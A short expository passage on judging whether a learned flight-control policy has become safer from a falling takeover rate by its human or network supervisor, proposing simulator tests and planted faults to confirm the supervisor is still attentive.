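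A falling takeover rate is better evidence that a policy has become safer when the rule for taking over stays fixed. Cai and colleagues used a network in place of a human, and it applies the same rule throughout, so a fall in its takeovers can't come from inattention. WHIRL's operator also followed a written rule, but a person can drift from a rule without noticing.

The most direct way to check whether a policy has improved is still to test it without the supervisor, usually in a simulator if it flies an aircraft. On real flights, testers could occasionally plant faults, as in the earlier proposal for testing safety pilots. If the supervisor catches the planted faults as often as before but takes over less often on ordinary flights, the policy has probably improved.
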